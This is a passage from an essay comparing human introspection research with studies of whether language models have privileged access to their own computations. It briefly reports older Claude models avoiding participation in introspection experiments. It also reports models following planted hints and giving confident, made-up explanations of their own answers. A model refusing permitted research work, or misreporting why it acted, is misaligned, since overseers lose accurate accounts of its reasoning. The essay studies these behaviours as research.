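| Trained on the characters' choices | .54 | .50 |
| Also trained to report weights | .74 | .75 |

The first row shows how well a model could do by guessing from common sense. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The results are close to the .80 that people achieved in one study of rental homes, although those people had not practiced reporting weights.

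Training on reports also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the models' choices for Jean Valjean came from general beliefs about him and about cereal, and their reports could have come from the same beliefs. Another model might have reported the weights just as well. The training may also have taught the models to express a vague preference as a number.

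For the random preferences, the untrained model is a description-only observer, and the trained models clearly beat it. An informed observer would be harder to arrange, because a second model fine-tuned on Macbeth's choices would acquire his preferences too, and could probably report them as well as the first. A fairer observer would read the choices in its prompt and try to infer the weights without having learned to choose that way itself.

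Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. They point out that training a model to choose low ceilings may also teach it to say that it likes them. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from the model monitoring its decisions as it makes them. The experiment rules out common beliefs as the main source of the reports, but it doesn't rule out stored self-knowledge.

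### Explaining a model's hidden states

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained both subjects and observers to explain the subjects' computations. They hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. Barez and colleagues list this "privileged access hypothesis" among the core hypotheses of research on the inner workings of models. Li, Guo and colleagues left each subject unchanged and trained a copy of it to give the explanations, so strictly speaking the copy explained the original.

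One task was to describe features, which are patterns of numbers that appear more or less strongly in a model's hidden states depending on the text. If a pattern is strong at "Tokyo," "NYC" and "Paris," a good description would be "city names." The researchers took features of Llama 3.1 8B that others had found and labeled, inserted each pattern into the explainer's input as if it were a word, and asked the explainer what kind of text made the pattern strong.

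The researchers scored the answers in two ways. For new features, another language model judged how well the description matched the existing label. They also gave the explainers whole hidden states, which have no labels. For these, a model used the description to estimate how strongly each word of various texts would match the hidden state, and the score was the correlation between its estimates and the true values. The table gives both scores out of 100.

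| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The copy did much better than Qwen, especially on whole hidden states, but no better than Llama 3 8B. Song, Hu and Mahowald had warned that similarity alone could produce this pattern. In a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B, the version trained to follow instructions described Gemma's features better (57.1) than Gemma's own copy did (43.5).

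These observers received the subject's hidden states, unlike observers that see only text. But each model family learns its own way of encoding information as numbers, so the subject's encoding was unfamiliar to Qwen. Li and colleagues added a learned conversion between encodings to help. When they improved the conversion for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, its score on whole hidden states rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The copy's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from already using the subject's encoding, which a closely related model also uses.

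Knowing the code also helped the copy learn from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. This would help anyone who has to pay for labels, but it doesn't show that the copy had information no other model could get.

### Predicting the effect of a change

In two other tasks, Li and colleagues asked how a change would affect the subject's answer. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each to explain itself and the other.

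In one of these tasks, the researchers change the subject's hidden states. The subject reads "Paris is the capital of" and chooses from a list of countries. The researchers then replace some of its hidden states with those it computed for "Rome is the capital of," and see whether it now answers "Italy." The explainer receives the text and the inserted hidden states, and predicts whether the answer will change and to what.

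In the other task, the researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice exam question, choosing the letter at random. They asked the explainer whether the subject's answer would change if they removed the hint, and what the answer would then be. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right on both points.

| Explainer | Hidden states: about Qwen | Hidden states: about Llama | Hints: about Qwen | Hints: about Llama |
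|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 64.0 | 41.7 | 83.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama | 54.1 | 48.6 | 58.1 | 63.8 |

In both tasks, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it, so general skill can't account for the results. But neither task included a model closely related to the subject, so similarity could still explain the advantage, as it seems to for features. Without training, Qwen got only 5% right about its hidden states and 9% about hints.

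In the task with hidden states, much of the advantage remained even when models couldn't see what the researchers had inserted. Another copy of Qwen, trained without that information, still got 59.9% right, more than Llama got with it. A copy of Llama trained without the information also beat Qwen, 45.2% to 41.7%. These copies must have relied on the rest of the question, and it probably helped that they could work out how they would normally answer it.

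Working out one's own answer is even more useful in the task with hints. Suppose the hint is B, but without it Qwen would answer C and Llama would answer D. When asked about itself, Qwen can work out that it would answer C, which differs from B, and predict that removing the hint would change its answer to C. If Llama uses the same method to predict Qwen's answer, it predicts a change to D. Llama is right that the answer would change but wrong about the new answer, so its prediction counts as a mistake.

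Li and colleagues also scored the two parts of the prediction separately. In predicting the answer Qwen would give without the hint, Qwen scored 90.6 and Llama scored 71.6. Qwen can do this part by answering the exam question as it normally would, without knowing what influenced its answer.

The question of whether the hint mattered is closer to what Nisbett and Wilson asked their subjects. With changed and unchanged answers weighted equally, Qwen led by 16.5 points when this question was about itself (87.0 against 70.5), while Llama led by only 2.9 points when it was about Llama (74.2 against 71.3).

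This may be because the two models received different hints. Qwen's hints gave an answer to the question itself, while Llama's gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question." A random hint should differ from the model's own answer about 75% of the time. In the test questions, removing the hint changed Qwen's answer 67% of the time and Llama's 37%. So Qwen seems to have followed about nine in ten of the hints that differed from its own answer, and Llama about half.

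Qwen could simply work out its own answer and say that the hint mattered if it differed from that answer. By these estimates, this rule would be right about 92% of the time for Qwen but only 62% for Llama. Llama also had to identify which of the hints it disagreed with would change its answer, and it had little advantage over Qwen at doing so. If this is right, most of the large self-advantage in the hint experiment came from self-prediction, and little came from knowledge of influences.

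### Whether explanations help others predict a model

People usually explain a decision in their own words, without predicting what would happen if one detail were different. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether a model's explanations of this kind help someone else predict its other decisions. If a model's main stated reason for answering that a patient probably has heart disease is his age, a reader should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient.

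The study covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and others, or chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers paired each description with a similar one, making 7,000 pairs in all. Except in the car dilemmas, the two descriptions in a pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features.

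For each pair, five other models, the predictors, saw the first description and the subject's answer to it, then predicted its answer to the second. They did this once without the subject's explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit of the explanation by the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without the explanations and 81.44% with them, so the explanations removed about 36% of the predictors' errors. Across models, this reduction ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Across topics, it ranged from 6% for the car dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

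Some explanations misled the predictors. About 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men.

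An explanation could help a predictor simply because it is sensible, no matter who wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each subject's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family and excluded predictors related to the explainer. The table shows the average gains.

| Subject's family | Subject's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
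|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.)

All five differences are statistically significant but small. They are percentages of the errors predictors made without an explanation, and those predictors were wrong in slightly less than 30% of cases. The subject's own explanation thus produced only about 5 to 12 more correct predictions per 1,000 than another model's. The other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% as much benefit as the subject's own, as we would expect if most of an explanation's value comes from beliefs the models share about subjects such as hearts and salaries.

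The small remainder does seem to reflect real differences between models. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized how recently she had joined, while Claude listed several factors, including her low salary and her education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee who was better educated and had stayed longer. All five predictors were right when they read the subject's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

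However, each observer explained its own judgment. It wasn't asked to describe any other model, and it had no record of the subject's behavior. An observer trained on the subject's past judgments might have learned that GPT-5.2 gives weight to how long people have been in a job, and might have explained its answer as well as GPT-5.2 did.

### Private reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that can see this reasoning when it explains its answer has evidence that the observers lack. If it has just written that the employee's short time in the job is a concern, it can explain its answer by repeating this. Its knowledge would be privileged only because the observers had not seen the reasoning.

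The researchers acknowledge this problem and point to the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning but still had an advantage. This advantage was the smallest of the five, at 1.7 points, and fell to 0.8 when they included all the Gemma models instead of the best three. They also turned off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and swapped the two models' explanations.

| Amount of reasoning | Claude's advantage | GPT-5.2's advantage |
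|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Low | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| High | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Private reasoning may explain part of Claude's advantage, but clearly not all of it. The 8.9 for GPT-5.2 has a wide uncertainty interval, from 4.5 to 13.2, so it doesn't show that reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's advantage.

Turning off reasoning doesn't completely solve the problem, because the researchers randomized whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. A model that explains first can use the explanation to reach its answer, as it would use private reasoning. The explanation may then be accurate because it helped produce the answer, without the model looking back at anything. Comparing the advantage for explanations written before and after the answer would show how much this matters.

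### Unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations

Exam hints and patient records are convenient to study because researchers know in advance what might affect the model's answer. *Would this change your answer?* instead studies unexpected behavior in response to ordinary prompts, most of them from real users. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that included randomNum(max, min), a function that picks a random whole number. Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11.

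To find out why, an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, edited the prompt and collected new answers. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers to the original prompt. When the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," Gemma made it in 1 of 30. The original names seem to have led Gemma to expect a maximum and a minimum, although its step-by-step account of the function was correct.

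The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether renaming the two words would change the answer. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The investigator had thought all of these edits worth testing, so even those without an effect were plausible, and subjects and observers couldn't do well just by rejecting implausible ones.

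Training on these questions also helped models with other kinds of questions. For example, researchers showed Qwen3-8B posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, along with a user's opinion. After Qwen gave a verdict that agreed with the user, the researchers asked whether its verdict would have been different without the opinion. Before training, Qwen answered yes every time. Afterward, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had no such training, answered yes in 67% and 12% of those cases, respectively.

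Only Qwen had been trained on the task in that comparison. To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and trained both again on the same number about Llama. Each then answered about 1,500 new questions about Qwen or 1,400 about Llama. Neither model did better on questions about itself than the other model did.

All four trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. A capable reader who had never seen the subject's record could therefore infer most of what the trained models got right about the causes of the behavior.

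In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which edits would affect Gemma-3-27B, with or without descriptions of Gemma's hidden states from one of three tools. Its AUC was .814 without a tool and between .808 and .812 with one. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but a review of one tool's descriptions found that they explicitly identified the detail as a cause of the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This doesn't show that Gemma lacks the information, because its hidden states may contain that relationship in a form that the tools miss.

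### Why the results differ

*Would this change your answer?* contrasts its finding with a self-advantage reported in what it cites as a 2026 paper by Li and colleagues. That result comes from the hint experiment described above, which appears in a revised version of their 2025 paper. The table compares the three designs in which both a model and an observer explained what influenced an answer.

| | Exam hints | Swapped explanations | Edits to ordinary prompts |
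|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Choosing A, B, C or D | Judging a short description | Something unexpected in a reply |
| Required response | The answer without the hint, and whether it differs | A written explanation | Yes or no |
| Observer's training on the subject | About 12,600 examples | None | About 23,900 examples |
| Subject's answer visible to the observer | No | Only observers with the same answer | Yes |
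| Self-advantage | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama | 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain | None found |

Model size can't explain the disagreement about hints and edits, because both studies used Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. A lack of training also can't explain why the observers did worse than the subjects in the hint experiment, because both received the same amount.

*Would this change your answer?* suggests two explanations. Such advantages may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none when they asked GPT-4o and Llama 70B about hints. Or ordinary prompts may be so varied that both models were still learning the subject's general habits, and with more training the subject might also have begun to use private information.

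Li and colleagues' results for features suggest that the second explanation is wrong, though it remains possible. The subject's copy had its largest lead over Qwen when the models had little training, and Qwen partly caught up with more. If private information about prompt edits worked similarly, the subject should have had an advantage after little training. But reading a feature and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks, so training the models on different amounts of prompt-edit data would be a better test.

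Training also changes the subject, so it could become worse at predicting how it originally behaved. To check this, the researchers trained a version of Qwen with an added penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost the same. This version predicted the effects of edits no better than before.

The most likely explanation is that self-prediction helped with the hints and not with the edits. In the hint experiment, a model could get most of the credit by working out a single letter that the observer didn't know. In the edit experiment, both models could already see the subject's original reply. To simulate the effect of an edit, the subject would have had to work out a new reply, perhaps several paragraphs long, and compare it with the original before answering yes or no. Binder and colleagues' models couldn't predict even simple properties of long answers.

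The small advantage in the study of swapped explanations, about one extra correct prediction in 100, may not conflict with these results. With only about 1,500 test questions, chance could easily hide a difference that small. So the failure to find an advantage with prompt edits is evidence against a large advantage, but only weak evidence against a small one.

The two studies do disagree about whether models' explanations are useful. *Would this change your answer?* also gave predictors the subjects' explanations of their unexpected behavior. These explanations didn't help unless the subjects had been trained to give them. Even then, they helped only weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

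Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, a patient's record has only a few features, so an explanation that names the right one is easy to apply to the next patient, whereas an explanation of one odd sentence in a long reply may not mention the edit that the predictor has to judge. Second, explanations help strong predictors less. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points but that of Gemini 3 Flash, which was already more accurate, by only 4.8.

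A variation on the hint experiment could separate a model's ability to predict its own answers from its knowledge of what influences them. The researchers would tell both explainers how the subject answers without the hint, and use hints that the subject follows about half the time. The explainers would then only have to say which hints the subject follows. The researchers would also need a second observer, a model closely related to the subject, to test whether any remaining advantage is unique to the subject.

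## What equal scores and a self-advantage show about direct access

Even a perfectly designed experiment gives us only two scores, one for the subject and one for the observer, and these don't by themselves show how the subject arrived at her answers. Psychologists have mostly argued that equal scores show the subject inferred her answers, and AI researchers that a self-advantage shows some kind of special access. Both arguments rely on premises that the scores don't test.

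### From equal scores to inference

We can set out the reasoning of Bem and of Nisbett and Wilson in four steps:

1. Observers who know only the situation infer their answers from general beliefs.
2. Subjects' reports about themselves are no more accurate than the observers' answers.
3. Subjects who reported from direct access would be more accurate than observers who inferred.
4. Therefore the subjects did not report from direct access, and probably inferred their answers too.

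Comparing scores tests only the claim that subjects are no more accurate than observers. The claim that observers infer from general beliefs may be false, because an observer can instead imagine himself in the situation. A man who is asked how spilled coffee would affect his liking for a job applicant may picture the scene, notice slight irritation and answer that he would like the applicant less. He has used his own mind as a model of the subject's. If the subject reacts as he does, they may score equally because both introspected, although his reaction was imagined and hers was real.

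The observers in the job-applicant experiment could easily have done this, since the question was about their own liking. The problem doesn't arise when subjects are compared with something that has no reactions to consult, such as the recall percentages in the 1986 memory study.

The claim that direct access would make subjects more accurate can also be false. A man who steps on an old bathroom scale and a friend who guesses from the size of his jacket may be equally close to his true weight. Similarly, a subject with poor access to their own mind may be no more accurate than an observer who relies on a good general belief. And when observers are already almost perfect, as they were about what influenced judgments of the applicant's intelligence, subjects with direct access can hardly do better.

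Nisbett and Wilson draw a weaker and a stronger conclusion. The weaker one is that any access people may have is not enough to make their reports generally reliable. Frequent mistakes are enough to support this, without a comparison to observers. The stronger one is that even people's correct reports don't come from direct awareness. This depends on the comparison, and therefore on the premises about how observers answer and how access would affect accuracy.

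Subjects may also have access that they don't use. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic notes that people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect, and that a model might likewise introspect without showing it in its answers. Some of Anthropic's older models tended to avoid taking part in Lindsey's experiments, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A tie between such a model and an observer might therefore reflect the model's tendency to avoid the task more than a lack of access. The probes on models' hidden states raised a similar possibility, that a model contains private information that never reaches its reports.

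Nisbett and Wilson also had evidence that didn't depend on observers. In a 1969 experiment, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it. They gave some people a good reason, that the research was very important, and others a poor one, that the experimenter was curious. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, supposedly because they had justified continuing by deciding that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not report significantly less pain.

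Most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed found no significant difference in what people reported, despite differences in behavior or bodily responses. They asked the investigators for the correlations between reports and behavior. Only three still had the data, and all three found correlations close to zero. If people's evaluations of the shocks really changed, they didn't report the change, which is more direct evidence of poor access than subjects and observers scoring equally. But the researchers inferred the change from skin responses and learning, and something other than a new evaluation could have affected both.

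### What shared errors add

The best defense of the argument from equal scores is that subjects and observers often make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, both miss the same 60 of 100 four-option questions. If their mistakes were unrelated and the three wrong options were equally tempting, they would choose the same wrong option on about 20 of the 60. If they choose the same one on 55, their answers almost certainly have a common source. This argument doesn't depend on direct access being more accurate.

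The common source need not be a belief, however. Two people who look at the same optical illusion will both judge two equal lines to be unequal because their eyes and brains work alike, not because they infer it from a belief about lines. If people have an inner sense, it could also have flaws that people share, and an observer who imagined himself in the subject's place might then repeat her mistakes.

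A flawed inner sense does not easily explain the kind of mistakes people make. Shoppers overlooked the effect of the stockings' position, which is an implausible reason for preferring a pair, and readers wrongly credited the messy crib, which is a plausible reason for finding a story moving. A flawed inner sense would have to fail, by coincidence, exactly where common beliefs about causes are wrong. If people instead infer their reasons from those beliefs, we would expect these mistakes.

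Shared errors are good evidence that common beliefs influence people's reports, but much weaker evidence that nothing else does. Ana and Beth, for example, shared a mistaken belief about clumsiness but still had some personal information. To show that subjects have no such information, researchers would need to find that subjects and observers who know their past behavior score equally on individual cases.

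### From a self-advantage to direct access

The opposite argument runs as follows:

1. A subject reports on herself more accurately than an observer does.
2. She therefore has information, or a way of using it, that the observer lacks.
3. Only direct access could give her this.
4. Therefore she has direct access.

If subjects are more accurate about themselves than observers are, and luck, effort and general ability can't explain the difference, we can infer that the subjects have some additional resource. It is much more doubtful that this resource must be direct access. Ryle attributed people's advantage to a difference in "the supplies of the requisite data," in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *The Opacity of Mind*.

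On Ryle's view, the self-advantage should disappear if the observer has a complete record of the subject's behavior and can make full use of it. Morris and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether it would, because few people could make full use of 100 choices. If the advantage remained even when the observer made full use of a complete record, Ryle's explanation would fail, but the subject might still have relied on evidence that never shows in behavior.

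### Interpreting one's own inner speech

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed this possibility into a general theory of self-knowledge. He holds that people use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out both their own attitudes (such as beliefs, desires and decisions) and other people's (National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, 2011). He calls this the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory because the faculty receives only sensory material, including inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, and has to interpret it.

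Suppose a woman with a job offer in another city hears herself say inwardly, "Not another winter there," pictures a dark commute and feels her stomach sink. According to Carruthers, she concludes from this that she doesn't want the job, much as a friend would if she said the words aloud. She will usually be more accurate than her friend, because he can't hear the inner sentence or feel her stomach sink. But she may still misread the evidence, for example if her stomach is reacting to something she ate.

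Carruthers's theory therefore predicts a self-advantage without direct access to attitudes. Nisbett and Wilson denied access only to mental processes, while Carruthers also denies direct access to much of their content. Nisbett and Wilson illustrate their claim with an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which a person gives his mother's maiden name at once but, when asked how he came up with it, can only say that it just came to him.

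Most philosophers have instead assumed that people have privileged access to their own thoughts, and some have proposed a mechanism for it. David Armstrong and William Lycan argued for an inner sense that scans mental states somewhat as the eyes scan a room. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued for a dedicated monitoring mechanism. A defender of direct access can accept all of Nisbett and Wilson's findings by saying that people detect what they currently think or want, but rely on interpretation when someone asks them for causes.

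This reply is reasonable, because a person's mistake about why she liked a job applicant doesn't show that she was wrong about liking the applicant. But people who give mistaken explanations usually sound as confident as people who give correct ones, so a person's sense of simply knowing her own mind is poor evidence that she isn't interpreting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* also describes a problem specific to inner sense. Any sense organ can malfunction, so someone with a faulty inner sense might look at a tomato and judge that it is red but *seems* orange to her. Apparently this never happens. Lycan has since given up the theory.

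Comparing the subject's accuracy with an observer's can't decide between Carruthers and his opponents, because both expect the subject to be more accurate. Giving the observer some of the subject's private evidence would be more informative. If he heard her think aloud and then matched her accuracy, interpretation would be enough to explain it. If she were still more accurate, the result would be less clear, because she can't say aloud everything that goes through her mind. Misleading evidence might make a better test. If a researcher could prompt an inner phrase or image without the subject realizing where it came from, her report of what she wants would tend to follow it, according to Carruthers's theory. Direct access to the desire itself should protect her from that mistake.

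### Byrne's outward-looking route

According to the philosopher Alex Byrne, people know their own minds by thinking about the world, rather than by scanning their minds or interpreting evidence about themselves. His account starts from a remark by Gareth Evans, quoted in Conlan, Merlo and Wright's *Eyes Directed Outwards*, an essay on Byrne's work. Evans observed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts, such as armies and alliances, as you would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge transparent because a person looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world.

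Byrne turns the remark into a rule, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* gives as "If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*." Here *p* is any claim, such as that it is raining. As Markos Valaris notes in a reply to Byrne, following the rule is an inference from the world to the mind. It would be a bad inference about anyone else, since plenty of people don't know that it is raining. But a person who follows it about herself can hardly go wrong, because she must first conclude that *p*, and once she has, she believes it. Even someone who wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will correctly conclude that she believes it is.

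We can see how this produces a self-advantage by asking a woman whether she believes each of 100 statements. If she has a settled view on all of them and follows Byrne's rule, she gets 100 right. An observer who answers from his own view of the same facts gets 80 right if he agrees with her about 80 of the statements. She leads by 20 points although neither of them has looked inward and she has no evidence about herself that he lacks.

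Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects to the rule because considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. A man who has never thought about a third world war may form an opinion when someone asks. His answer correctly reports what he believes now, but he may not have believed it a minute earlier. Something similar could have happened to Bem and McConnell's subjects, who reported their new attitude as the one they had held a week before.

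The rule also covers only what a person believes, and not why she believes it. By thinking about the job applicant, a woman may learn whether she considers the applicant intelligent, but not whether the coffee stain affected her judgment. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, by Byrne and Boyle, Byrne argues that the account extends to other mental states, especially intentions. Even the extended account gives no reason to expect people to identify hidden influences well.

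The accounts differ most clearly over what an observer would need in order to match the subject.

| Account | What the subject uses | What an observer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theories | Common beliefs about causes | A description of the situation |
| Ryle | Her own behavior | A full record of her behavior |
| Carruthers | Her behavior, inner speech, images and feelings | Her private evidence as well |
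| Byrne | Her own view of the world | Knowledge of how she sees the world |
| Inner sense | A scan of the mental state itself | The same scan, or another way to detect the state |

If the observer used the record well, a self-advantage over an informed observer counts against the explanations in the first two rows. It doesn't help us choose among the other three.

### Reading off one's own computation

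Self-simulation in a language model is very similar to Byrne's route. To predict the second letter of its answer, "Fuji," the model considers the mountain rather than itself, and its prediction about itself is right because the same model produces the answer. The observers' mistakes also fit the comparison, since they resemble those of a man who assumes everyone shares his beliefs.

Whether this is introspection depends on the account of introspection we use. Singh and colleagues distinguish two families of accounts. In the first, a system knows its states by forming further states that represent them, through an inner sense or through thoughts about its thoughts. In the second, which includes the accounts of Carruthers and Byrne, a system knows its states through ordinary inference or by considering the world. Singh and colleagues say that the second kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve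 and that their criticism concerns only the first. A successful self-simulator might therefore know itself in roughly Byrne's way, at least if it represents the answer as its own, without introspecting in the first sense.

Lindsey also accepts that models are best at modeling themselves, but does not take this as evidence that they are aware of their own processing. Lindsey would call this ability self-modeling or self-simulation, and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. The statement "If someone asked me this, I would answer Fuji" is about the model's behavior, and the model can get it right without representing anything happening inside it.

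An earlier study that Lindsey describes illustrates the difference. It found that the mechanism a model uses to judge whether it knows of a person seems to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about that person. The model can therefore answer a question about its own knowledge without examining that knowledge. People may do something similar when they judge, from how familiar a question feels, that they will recognize the answer.

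Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires the missing element, a second-order representation. This is a state that represents another of the system's own states, rather than merely varying with it. They point out that a model needs its hidden states to judge whether a film review is positive, yet nobody thinks it is introspecting. All of a model's computation uses hidden states, so reading information from them can't be enough for introspection.

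They compare the requirement to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values stored in memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. They also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state become large enough. The rule could detect tampering reliably and beat any observer who sees only text. But it would not be a self-monitor, because it would respond to the hidden state without representing it as anything, just as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without representing it.

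By this standard, a self-advantage is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. The printing rule has an advantage without a second-order representation, and a system might represent its own states so inaccurately that an outsider did just as well. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as a separate condition that a test must also meet.

It is hard to tell when a system meets the second-order condition. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes any state represent another. They suggest looking for a state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also uses for something else, such as expressing doubt, and that researchers can separate from whatever cue triggers it. These criteria are sensible, but checking any of them requires looking inside the model, so an accuracy score cannot show whether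 a model meets them.

### Changing the state that a model reports

Researchers can partly test for direct access by altering a hidden state and checking whether the model's report changes with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show why accuracy alone isn't enough. They trained a small Llama model to report the activity of one of its own neurons, which is one of the many numbers it computes within a layer. Its reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they replaced the neuron's value with another number while the model was reading, its reports on neurons in late layers matched the true value no better than chance, unless they took the value at the last word.

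The model had apparently learned to estimate the number from something else that usually varies with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. When they included replaced values in the training, the problem mostly disappeared and the reports became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. They don't claim that the improved models represent their own states in Singh and colleagues' sense.

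Lindsey used a similar method on models without special training. In a technique called concept injection, the researcher records the pattern in a model's hidden states that goes with a word such as "dust," adds the pattern while the model is reading something unrelated, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. Under the best settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The model reported the injection before writing the word, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text, and an observer who read the conversation up to that point would have had no evidence of it.

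In another experiment, Lindsey set the model's answer to "bread" when bread was unrelated to the conversation, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to its earlier hidden states, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of bread. The model's report about its intention seems to depend on these private states, but its explanation is as unreliable as those of the people who justified choosing a face they had rejected.

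These experiments show that some reports depend on an internal state, which a comparison with observers can't show. They don't establish what the model detects. Lindsey suggests that it may detect only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this with a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and must bring it into everything. The prompt makes the hidden states unusual without anyone altering them directly.

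Given a choice between "injection" and "no injection," Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in about 49% of the gaslight trials but only 11% of the trials with a real injection. The researchers also gave models a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. These are Llama-3.1-70B's answers with one of the two wordings they tried.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
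|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama split the injection trials almost evenly between the two labels, so it could not identify the kind of interference. That supports Singh and colleagues' suspicion that it was reacting to irregularity in general. But the table shows that it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. Injections may disturb the model more than manipulated prompts do, or the model may have had a little information about where the disturbance came from.

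The gaslight test also doesn't test second-order representation, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A person can be well aware of a tune in her head without knowing whether the radio put it there. Conversely, a model could pass by learning the distinctive traces that injections leave. The control shows that success at noticing injections doesn't establish awareness of the injection as such.

### Thoughts that do not seem inferred

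The idea that minds represent their own states is best known for its use in theories of consciousness. The philosopher David Rosenthal holds that a mental state, such as pain or jealousy, is conscious when the person has a thought that she is in that state. He calls this a higher-order thought. It is usually not conscious itself, and would be only if the person had a further thought about it.

Having a thought about one's own mental state does not always make that state conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, give the example of a man who learns that he is jealous because someone he trusts tells him so. He now knows about his jealousy, but it need not have become conscious. For it to be conscious, his awareness of it has to seem direct to him. Their earlier article of the same title (Rosenthal and Weisberg, 2008) makes clear that an inference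 may still take place, as long as it does not seem to the person that one does.

The encyclopedia's account of Rosenthal's view includes a case that fits Bem's view too. A man unconsciously notices the spring in his step and the smile on his face, and unconsciously infers that he is cheerful. For Rosenthal, this is enough to make the man's cheerfulness conscious. An observer who saw him walk past could have drawn the same conclusion just as accurately. Equal scores are therefore no objection to Rosenthal's theory, even if they show that people infer their own states.

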